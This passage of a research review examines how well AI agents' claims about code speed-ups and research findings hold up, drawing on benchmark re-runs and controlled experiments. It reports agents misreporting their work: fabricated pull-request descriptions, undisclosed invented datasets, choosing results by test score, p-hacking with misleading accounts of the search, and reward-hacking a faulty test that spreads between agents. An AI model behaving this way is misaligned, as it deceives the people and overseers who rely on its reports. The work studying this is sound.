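In Sakana's case, the exploit may have been unintentional. One of the models could make an ordinary indexing mistake that leaves most of its kernel's output unwritten. The kernel would pass the check because of the leftover memory, and rank first because it does so little work. The system would then show it to the models as the best example so far and prompt them for more like it. Such a search can find and spread an exploit without any model recognising it as one. To learn whether a model knew its reported speed-up was misleading, researchers would have to look at its reasoning and what it told the user, or change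 its instructions and see whether the shortcut persists.

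## Software speed-ups run again on other machines and in real repositories

Agents also speed up ordinary software, such as web servers, compilers and data-analysis libraries. The baseline is usually the same program before the agent's change, so stale baselines cause less trouble than they did with GPU kernels, but the choice of workload causes more. A function that looks up customer records may take microseconds on ten records and minutes on ten million, and a change that speeds up one case can slow down the other.

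Several groups have re-run speed-ups of this kind, some from benchmarks and others from changes that agents proposed to real projects. People use the benchmarks, which supply a known good answer for each task, to judge how well agents optimise code. A score means little if the known good answer is not reliably faster.

### Reference answers that stop being faster

Three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, give an agent a public repository (a project's code and its change history) as it stood before a developer made the code faster. The agent has to speed up the code without breaking it. The benchmark then compares the agent's patch, or set of edits, with the developer's, called the reference patch.

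Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked all 740 reference patches by replaying each one three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for twelve replays per patch. The machines had Intel and AMD processors that Google began offering between 2019 and 2025.

They then applied each benchmark's rule for admitting tasks. GSO requires every selected performance test to run at least 1.2 times faster with the reference patch, or 1.1 times for some tasks with few tests. SWE-Perf times a project's unit tests 20 times on each version and requires a gain of more than 5% that a statistical test supports. SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched program's running time.

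| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the old code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Median variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

SWE-Perf's reference patches barely change the running time. The typical effect is 0.03% and the typical variation is 1.4 percentage points, so chance largely decides which version looks faster. Unusual noise is not the cause, since SWE-Perf's timings varied less than those of the other two. The comparison is slightly unfair to SWE-Perf, because its score counts only the part of a gain that the statistical test supports, while the other two figures are plain changes in running time. Still, 101 of the 138 tasks that ran had a median change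 within five points of zero.

Chen and colleagues think the workloads are a likely reason. SWE-Perf times unit tests that developers wrote to check whether the code works, and these tests may spend little time in the part the patch improves. GSO and SWE-fficiency use workloads designed to measure performance.

GSO's count is low for a different reason, which is that a task fails the check if even one test falls below the threshold in one replay. Most of its reference patches were faster every time. Four GSO tasks also failed to run properly, one because it needed processor instructions that not every machine has. Some of the 63 tasks that failed the check are therefore still useful, but an agent's result on one of them may depend on the machine used to score it.

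Le and colleagues found that few of the "faster" solutions in function-level benchmarks were measurably faster, and small workloads also explain much of this result. One task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every triple, so its work grows with the cube of the list's length. The faster solution stores the numbers it has already checked, which reduces the growth to the square of the length. But the longest list in the tests has six numbers, so there are only 20 triples to try.

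Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 tasks that had shown no significant difference in speed. On these tests, 24% or 25% of the supposedly faster solutions ran significantly faster, depending on which model wrote the tests. Among the 209 tasks where people had already found a likely improvement by reading the code, the share was 45% or 49%.

The models under evaluation also scored better with the new tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions were significantly faster than the ordinary ones on 150 of the 1,538 tasks with the original tests, and on 680 or 698 with the new ones. So a weak workload can hide a real speed-up, just as noise can produce a false one. However, the new tests are designed to strain slow code, in one case with strings of a million characters, and someone whose strings have ten characters would not notice the difference.

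### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Even with reliable timings, a benchmark has to combine hundreds of results into one score. Chen and colleagues compared eight entries on the public leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency. Each entry combines OpenHands, an open-source agent software, with a different language model. The order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs differs between the two leaderboards. GPT-5 comes seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

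GSO's score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the developer's reference patch, so a correct patch that achieves 90% of the developer's speed-up does not count.

SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. It divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the developer's, so that 1 is a tie, and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of one over each ratio. Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001. An agent that ties with the developer on 497 of the 498 tasks and scores 0.001 on the last one gets an overall score of 498 / (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33, compared with 1 if it had tied on all of them. A speed-up ten times the developer's on another task would hardly help, because it lowers the sum by only 0.9.

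A failed patch counts as no change to the code, so its ratio is one divided by the developer's speed-up. Failing a task that the developer sped up 500× therefore adds 500 to the sum, compared with 2 for a task sped up 2×, so a few tasks dominate the score. Across the eight entries, the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight. For Claude Opus 4.5, which ranks first, a single task accounted for a third of the weight.

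When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum, six of the eight entries changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third and GPT-5 from second to fifth. Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the correct value, and a heavy penalty for rare failures may suit some users. But a higher rank on SWE-fficiency doesn't necessarily mean an agent produces faster code on most tasks. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule reduced the number of pairs that the two leaderboards ranked differently from nine to six, so the scoring rule accounts for only part of the difference.

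The same data contain good evidence that agents can speed up real software. Chen and colleagues examined ten public entries for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had passed every replay. At least one entry had a correct patch that ran faster than the old code on 449 tasks, and at least one matched or beat the developer's patch on 384. Picking the best of ten favours lucky timings when the agent's and developer's results are close. This matters much less for the comparison with the old code, because the available gains on these tasks are usually large. However, these agents had tests written by someone else that showed them what to optimise.

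### A speed-up accepted in an hour

In open-source projects, nobody prepares the workload for the agent. An agent or a person proposes a change by opening a pull request, which contains a patch and a description. The project's maintainers then merge the patch into the code or close the request without merging it.

Qi and colleagues studied such requests from six agents, including GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Devin. They started with 71,677 agent pull requests opened by October 2025 in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. They narrowed these down with a text filter, then with language models, and finally by labelling the models' selection by hand, which left 1,262 that fixed a performance problem. Only 11% of these came with a performance test or benchmark.

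Devin's change to the scheduling software cal.com, with a claimed 85-fold speed-up, was one of those with a test. The function it changed builds the list of available appointment times. For each new date range, the old code went through all the time slots already created, so the work grew roughly with the square of the number of ranges. Devin's version keeps the slot boundaries in a sorted list and stops searching at the first match. The description of the change gives one time from before it and one from after, both for hundreds of date ranges.

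Devin also added a test that creates up to 2,000 date ranges and fails if the function takes more than two seconds. Three minutes after the request appeared, a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. About an hour later, another maintainer approved the change and the first maintainer merged it. Nobody posted new timings in the discussion.

A large gain is plausible because the new method avoids a lot of repeated work when there are many date ranges. The test offers some protection against a return to the old loop, which would exceed the time limit. But even with a one-second limit, the function could become 14 times slower than the 70 milliseconds Devin reported and still pass. The test also doesn't measure the gain for an ordinary calendar with a few date ranges. Qi and colleagues didn't re-run this change, so the 85-fold figure still rests on Devin's own measurement.

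Half of the accepted fixes were merged within about 1.2 hours, and only 3% of the discussions of rejected fixes include a request for a measurement. In one discussion that did, Copilot had stored some values used by a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim to avoid repeated lookups. A reviewer asked what this saved in practice, and Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described." The pull request closed four hours after it opened.

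Qi and colleagues found that how often a project had merged agents' earlier pull requests predicted whether it would accept a performance fix better than anything they measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Fixes that came with a measurement were accepted no more often than the others. A merge is therefore weak evidence that a speed-up is real.

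### Rejected and merged fixes run again

Qi and colleagues re-ran two groups of fixes, using a different method for each. From the rejected fixes, they drew 30 whose descriptions reported a measurement, and 23 of those ran. A Claude Opus agent timed the old and new code three times each in the same container, an isolated software environment. It used the workload or benchmark from the pull request if there was one, but had to build its own for 16 of the 23.

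A claim counted as holding if the measured gain was at least half the claimed gain, so a claimed 2× speed-up needed to reach 1.5×. If the description gave no number, the new code needed a speed-up of at least 1.2×. By this fairly generous standard, 6 of the 23 claims held, 4 held partly and 13 failed. Of the 13 failures, six ran slower than the old code, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change described.

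Three runs are too few to settle a claim of a few per cent, but some of the failures were too large to be noise. A change to the build tool rsbuild had a claimed speed-up of 2–7× but ran at 0.40× the old speed on 1,000 file paths. A change to an add-on for the 3D program Blender made a benchmark 57 times slower. The agent's "before" and "after" profiles of the Blender change came from the same version of the code, so they could not have shown its effect.

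In two of the 23, the description didn't match the code. One was described as splitting a web application into smaller files, but the patch contained no such change, and the built program was byte-for-byte identical to the old one. The other was the fix that lacked the reordering in its description. Its code did run 1.95 times faster, but for a different reason. Both are fabrication in the sense used here. A maintainer could have found either mismatch by reading the patch, without running any timing tests.

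The main weakness of this experiment is its workloads, because a real gain would count as a failure if Claude built a workload that missed the situation the original agent was optimizing for. Qi and colleagues also timed the changed code directly, not a whole application in normal use. They chose only rejected fixes with a reported measurement, so the 6 in 23 doesn't estimate how often agents' claims hold in general.

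They tested the merged fixes more carefully, choosing 30 that changed a test and that they could build and run without a network, database or GPU. They timed each version 12 times at three workload sizes, alternating between old and new code. A fix counted as delivering a speed-up only if it made the code at least 5% faster on the largest workload, the difference was statistically significant, and the result was consistent with any number in the fix's description.

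Of the 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the speed-up they claimed, 3 were faster but fell short of the claimed number, and 9 showed no significant gain or ran slower. Ten descriptions gave a number for the speed-up, and the measurements supported four of them. These results can't be compared directly with those for the rejected fixes, because the samples and the standards differ. The higher share of successes among merged fixes (18 of 30, against 6 of 23 for rejected ones) therefore doesn't show that maintainers can recognise good fixes. The selection of merged fixes may have made them look worse, since it favoured small changes whose gains easily disappear when a compiler optimises the code.

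Whether a fix made the code faster often depended on the size of the workload. In one Java library, an agent replaced a search through every key in a small table with a binary search, which halves the range at each step. The new version was 9% slower with four keys, the number in the agent's own test, but 4.8 times faster with 600. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes, so a result measured at a single size depends partly on which size was chosen.

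Qi and colleagues also generated tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the old and new code. In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way its description didn't mention. The Java binary search could miss a key if the keys had been inserted in descending order, which the project later corrected. In another project, a rate limiter that should block clients who send too many requests let some of them through once more than 1,024 clients were active. A test that measures only running time would count both changes as ordinary speed-ups.

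The agents' own tests rarely caught such problems. Of the 28 fixes whose tests ran on the old code, 17 had tests that also passed on it, so those tests couldn't be used to distinguish the two versions. One test for rsbuild, in a fix outside this group, allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code 41 microseconds, so the operation could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

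### Whether the stated reason is right

In *Below the Stopwatch*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) collected 1,343 agent pull requests that aimed to make Python software faster or lighter. In 57.3% of them, the agent gave only reasoning, or nothing, to support its claim of an improvement. The agent cited a benchmark in only 16.5% and stated the size of the improvement in 31.4%.

Most of the descriptions gave a reason for the improvement, such as reading a file once instead of repeatedly. Sehgal and colleagues tested these explanations as well as the speed. A program has to ask the operating system each time it reads a file, so a change that avoids repeated reading should reduce the number of these requests. They listed the expected sign for each type of explanation before measuring anything.

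They then gave another agent, Claude Code, the old and new code and had it write a workload. It did not see the description or the claim, so it could not tailor the workload to the claimed result. The workload had to run at least 80% of the changed lines, or 50% for very large changes. Claude Code succeeded for 91 of the first 150 requests, at a cost of about $0.37 per request, and 82 of those remained after further checks.

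Each timing round ran the old code, then the new code, then the old code again. Comparing the two old-code runs shows how much timings vary when the code hasn't changed. The researchers excluded one request because its two sets of old-code timings differed by more than 5%. For the rest, the difference was at most 3.5%. They called a change faster only if its median time fell by at least 5% and all ten of its runs were faster than all ten runs of the old code.

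By this measure, 32 of the 82 changes made the software faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. The output also changed in 42 cases, and only 14 of the 82 changes made the software faster without changing its output. Some of the differences in output, such as a new error message, may have been intentional.

The expected sign appeared in 28 of the 32 changes that were faster and in 3 of the 22 that were slower. Copilot said its change to mlflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, transferred files in larger pieces. Read requests fell from 17,215 to 4,063 for the same amount of data, and the running time fell by 18%, which is good evidence for both the speed-up and Copilot's explanation of it.

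Many of the other matches are weaker evidence. Half of the 28 are supported only by hardware counters, mainly the count of instructions the processor executed, which almost any speed-up reduces. Among the faster changes, this count fell nearly as often for explanations the agent had not given as for those it had.

A program can also finish sooner while using more of the computer's resources. Copilot changed the photo program iPhotron to load images on demand, and the running time fell by 12%. But the new version made 3.5 times as many requests to the operating system and used 32% more processor time, spread over 32 threads instead of 19. On a machine with few spare processors, the same change could make the program slower.

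Because the agent that writes the workload doesn't see the claim, it may test a different part of a large change, or never create the conditions in which an improvement matters, such as repeated requests for a stored result. Sehgal and colleagues removed such cases when they found them, but any that remain would make the claims look worse than they are. For another iPhotron change, the agent put 500 unrelated files in the folder of thumbnail images, and the new code ran 11 times slower. A user without unrelated files in that folder might see no slowdown.

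Another limitation is that each change ran on only one machine. Timing the old code twice can't reveal bias from where the new code sits in memory, and Mytkowicz and colleagues showed that such bias can reverse a small result. The 5% threshold helps, but rerunning the cases near it on other machines would help more. The sample is also small, with up to 15 requests from a single project.

Despite these limits, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that the rejected fixes did poorly only because Qi and colleagues had picked bad ones. Sehgal and colleagues processed their requests in random order, without selecting for rejection or for a reported measurement, and still found a clear speed-up in fewer than half. Of the changes whose descriptions cited a benchmark, 8 of 14 were faster, compared with 12 of the 38 backed by reasoning alone. These groups are too small to show that citing a benchmark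 makes a claim more trustworthy.

### Agents and human authors

Human developers also propose speed-ups without measuring them, so a low rate of evidence is not necessarily specific to agents. An early comparison, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), found that humans reported some validation of their performance changes in 63.6% of pull requests, compared with 45.7% for agents. But it covered 324 agent pull requests and only 83 human ones, and the human ones came from more popular projects.

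The same team has since repeated the comparison on a larger scale. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 agent requests with 1,130 human requests from the same set of projects, matched by week up to June 2026. This time agents reported validation in 82.3% of requests and humans in 80.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agents were behind in the first half of the period and slightly ahead in the second.

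These percentages use a loose definition of validation, which includes arguments from reading the code. Among requests with some validation, 57.2% of those by humans and 46.1% of those by agents relied mainly on benchmarks. That gap also closed. The agents' share rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later, when the human share was 58.7%, so the older figures no longer describe how agents report their work.

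Peng and colleagues found benchmarks in a much larger share of agent requests than the 16.5% that Sehgal and colleagues found. Part of the difference is that the 46.1% figure from Peng and colleagues covers only requests with validation. The share of all agent requests is about 37%. Peng and colleagues also covered more programming languages and counted a unit test with times before and after the change as a benchmark.

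Agents and humans both report performance incompletely. About half of the pull requests with validation contain no performance figure that Peng and colleagues' software could extract, though it read only text and so missed figures in screenshots. Storing results to avoid recomputing them usually uses more memory to gain speed. Of the 96 pull requests that did this and reported a gain in speed or data access, only 17 also reported higher memory use. The proportions were almost the same for agents and humans.

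Maintainers still merged fewer of the agents' requests (54.4%) than of human requests (73.3%). Much of this overall gap arose because human authors often merged their own requests without approval, so it is not good evidence that the agents' changes were worse. In five projects that Qi and colleagues examined closely, maintainers merged agent and human requests equally often once someone other than the author had approved them.

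Peng and colleagues did not run any of the code. They warn that agents may have learned to write descriptions that look like a human's benchmark report without measuring any better, and the text of a pull request doesn't show whether this has happened. Qi and Sehgal and their colleagues did not re-run human pull requests by the same methods, so it is unknown whether agents' claims fail more often than people's. Some human speed-ups also fail on other systems. Qi and colleagues cite a 2016 study of 98 JavaScript optimisations by human developers, 16% of which ran slower on at least one of the programs that execute JavaScript.

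## Controlled experiments on which results agents report

Rerunning an agent's code can show that a number is wrong, but not how the agent came to report that number instead of another. Agents seldom list the variants they discarded, and a log of ordinary work doesn't show what the agent would have done if its favourite variant had scored badly. To find out, researchers can build a temptation into a task, such as a test set that the agent could peek at. They run the task many times with and without a change to one feature, then compare the reports. Since everything else stays the same, any difference comes from that feature or from chance.

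### Four temptations in an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry a research project from idea to finished paper. A system can do well on a familiar task because its language model has memorised the answers, so they invented a new task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to devise and train a model that predicts the labels.

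Luo and colleagues first tested whether the systems would choose easy datasets. They made 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled them, and asked each system to choose four. Beside each name they put an invented "best score so far", which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. It did much the same in another 1,000 runs without the scores. The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in 350 of 1,000 research plans. With the scores visible, 47% of its selections came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when the scores were removed. Easy datasets produce impressive scores, although a high existing score is also harder to beat.

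Luo and colleagues next tested whether the systems would peek at the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test set. Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory scored above the expected maximum once, with 71%, and The AI Scientist v2 did so five times, with four scores between 97% and 100%.

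Agent Laboratory had scored its model on only part of the benchmark, and The AI Scientist v2 had used a sample of the data or made up a new dataset. Neither system had peeked. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in a run that stayed below the ceiling, and recorded faster prototyping as the reason in its logs. Neither of those two Agent Laboratory papers mentioned the change, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either. Presenting such a score as a result on the original benchmark is fabrication in the sense used here, even if the agent made the change only to shorten the run.

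The third test offered two equally good measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues mislabelled some of the test rows so that one measure or the other came out lower, then checked whether the systems reported only the higher one. Each system did 40 runs. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the higher one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 runs and only the shape measure in three. The shape measure was the higher one in those three runs, but three are too few to show that the system favours the higher measure. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 runs and neither in 16, in which it reported others, such as the training loss, instead.

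Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in the metric test. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill from its honesty, and by that distinction the test mostly showed a lack of skill.

### Choosing by the test score

The fourth test showed the clearest bias. Both systems judge their own trials and carry the best one forward. They should judge by the validation data, which researchers set aside for such choices, and use the test data only once, at the end. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues picked five trials that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They ran each system's judging step ten times per project to choose the best trial. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the trial with the best validation score had the worst test score, and repeated the runs.

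| System | Test scores | Chose the best trial on validation | Chose the worst trial on validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

With the test scores reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the trial with the worst validation score about half the time. Reversing the scores would have made no difference if the systems had ignored them. A careful researcher might also distrust a trial that does well on validation and badly on the test, which could explain part of the move away from the trial with the best validation score. But a trial with the opposite pattern is just as suspicious, and the systems picked it more often.

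This selection effect is built into the software, because the developers gave the judging step access to the test scores. It can occur without any intent on the language model's part. The developers could remove much of the bias by withholding those scores until the system has made its choice.

Press coverage described the findings more harshly than the paper did. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, Shah told a conference on research integrity that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper documents undisclosed datasets and choices based on test scores, and attributes the datasets to a preference for quick solutions. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were worth taking seriously and added that such systems already come with warnings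 that people must oversee every stage.

### What the logs add to the paper

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these faults. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked the model whether it was present. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74.0%.

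The size of that gain depends partly on whether the faults were planted or occurred naturally. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand. For leakage, they describe altering the code and logs but not the paper. If the paper was unchanged, it could not have revealed the fault. Accuracy also rose most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%. For choosing by test score, which did occur naturally, it rose from 53.5% to 70.0%, so logs and code help with real faults too.

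Even with the logs and code, the checker was right 74% of the time, which would still make it hard to use. It wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects and missed about 22% of the flawed ones. If one project in ten were flawed, it would flag about 35 in every 100, and only about eight of those would be flawed.

### Asking for a compelling finding

The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a model from early 2025, and many Agent Laboratory runs did little better than guessing. Newer agents are much better analysts. Several groups have tested whether these agents are also more careful about which results they report, mostly by looking for p-hacking.

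A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which happens by chance in about one test out of 20 when there is no real effect. P-hacking means trying different outcomes, subgroups or methods until one gives a significant result, then reporting it as though it had been the only test.

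In November 2026, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich gave agents data from an imaginary trial of an employment programme (*Inference After Coding Agents*). The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and health, each measured at six and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The prompt let the agents explore the data freely and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

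OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. A test chosen in advance and reported honestly would have been significant about 5% of the time.

Someone who tested 18 independent outcomes once each and reported the best would report a significant result 60% of the time. Opus 5.5's rate is no higher than this, so testing each outcome once could account for it. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna probably also searched through subgroups and different forms of the analysis.

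The analyses themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the programs GPT-6-Luna had chosen on new datasets with no effect, the programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Rerunning a program on the original data would have returned the same misleading p-value, so the problem became visible only with new data. The prompt also encouraged the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was, so a report could disclose the search and still give a p-value that was far too small.

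To measure how strongly an agent selects analyses by their results, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent from the same starting point on random subsamples of the data. They also ran its original analysis on each subsample and grouped the subsamples by whether the p-value was at least as good as the one first reported. An agent that ignored the results when choosing an analysis would choose the original one equally often in both groups. GPT-6-Luna chose it again in 10.1% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others.

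The ratio of the choice rate in favourable subsamples to the overall choice rate gives a correction factor for the p-value. This correction reduced the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it required 640 extra runs of the agent per analysis and missed some real effects. In a version of the trial with a real effect on employment, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test rejected the hypothesis of no effect 50% of the time.

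### How the request changes the result

A narrower question leaves an agent less room to search. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a classic economics study of fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The prompt fixed the general method but asked for the most statistically compelling finding. GPT-6-Luna selected its original analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, a much weaker preference than in the imaginary trial. The correction raised the p-value of that analysis from 0.025 to 0.043.

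Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no measurable selection on the same data. In one run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, so it might have been following a known answer, but it behaved the same way when the researchers disguised the data. Its good record here didn't carry over to another task, where it reported significant results on 74% of the datasets with no effect.

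Readers also can't rely on what an agent writes about its own search. On survey data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna described its extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model." It then picked the outcome with the clearest estimate. It chose that analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others.

Agents have also responded to prompts that only state a belief. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, four research questions on which scholars disagree. For each question, half the agents had a prompt stating one view, and half had a prompt stating the opposing view. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

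On the immigration question, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing politics. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first and diverged as the agents decided what to try next. When one agent found that immigration was associated with lower support for welfare, it treated this as evidence. An agent with the opposite belief found almost the same thing, attributed it to differences between countries, and changed the model. Each group then chose a final result that favored its belief more than its average result did.

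Most of these reports looked sound when read individually. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers judged whether each analysis was defensible, but a summary of one analysis gives no information about the other 99.

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got a similar result with Sonnet 4.6, but with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. GPT-6-Luna ignored a stated opinion but gave way almost every time it was asked for something compelling. Tests on one generation of models can go out of date within months, and improvement under one kind of pressure is weak evidence of improvement under another.

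Pressure can also affect the wording of a conclusion more than the numbers. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported it rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, but both increases could be due to chance. Claude Code's verdict on the hypothesis changed even though its estimates hardly did. Someone who only checked the report's tables against the regression output would miss the change in verdict.

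In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a similar nudge led agents to invent numbers. The agents were repeating published analyses, some of which they could not complete with the files they had. Under neutral instructions, they said so. When the prompt encouraged them to match the original paper, they filled the gaps with plausible values taken from its text. Average accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because it rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex.

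### Teams that see each other's results

All these agents worked alone, but many current systems run several agents that share code and results to build on each other's findings. If one agent cheats and the shared record shows that the cheat worked, the others may copy it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments, each with its design and main analysis fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The tasks were programming problems with one faulty test that required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer.

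When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of four or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. When that sentence was included in the instructions for single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

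From the second round on, agents could read their teammates' earlier code. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of that gap may come from the problems, since a problem that tempted one agent would probably tempt its teammates too. To remove this difference, Vaid also planted records. With no cheat in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with a single accepted one, 96% did. The same change raised the rate for gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

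Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent still saw the code, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 34% of these agents cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to learn from the record both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. The label affects whether they think it is allowed, but even rejected code shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

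Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already listed it as accepted. Vaid cites a September 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents in research swarms reported a cheat to the group but had no way to stop it from spreading.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission had a label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although those networks also had a planted cheater. So exposure to a cheater does not always lead other agents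 to cheat, and the 44% could be very different with other problems.

Cheating carried over from one problem to the next within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

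For a team that runs experiments, the danger is a shared list of results that a weak check has approved. Sakana's kernel-writing system used such a list, showing its models the fastest kernels that had passed so far. Once an exploit is on the list, ten agents may report the same large speed-up because they read the same code, so their agreement counts as only one result.

### From planted temptations to ordinary work

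Agents can't pass Vaid's problems without cheating, and they have nothing true to find in the imaginary employment trial. Ordinary research tasks usually offer some honest way to succeed, so the rates of 94% and 98% are not estimates of how often agents mislead people at work. One model also accounts for about 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments, and the ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid notes another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

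The p-hacking persisted when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated their test on realistic data. They took data from three published economics studies and shuffled the treatment or invented one, so that no effect existed. GPT-6-Luna reported significant results on 97% of these datasets.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose staff use an agent to analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. In some sessions the agent suggested p-hacking, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. Some employees asked whether there was any valid reason to remove a date that was preventing a significant result. The company now audits finished sessions for attempts like these. The paper doesn't report how often they happened, so it shows only that they occur outside the laboratory.

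*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by contrast, found no sign that agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a stronger case. It reports two longer case studies, in which agents carried out whole AI research projects. The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few, however, to rule out a problem that occurs in one project in ten.

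## Repeating published experiments whose results are known

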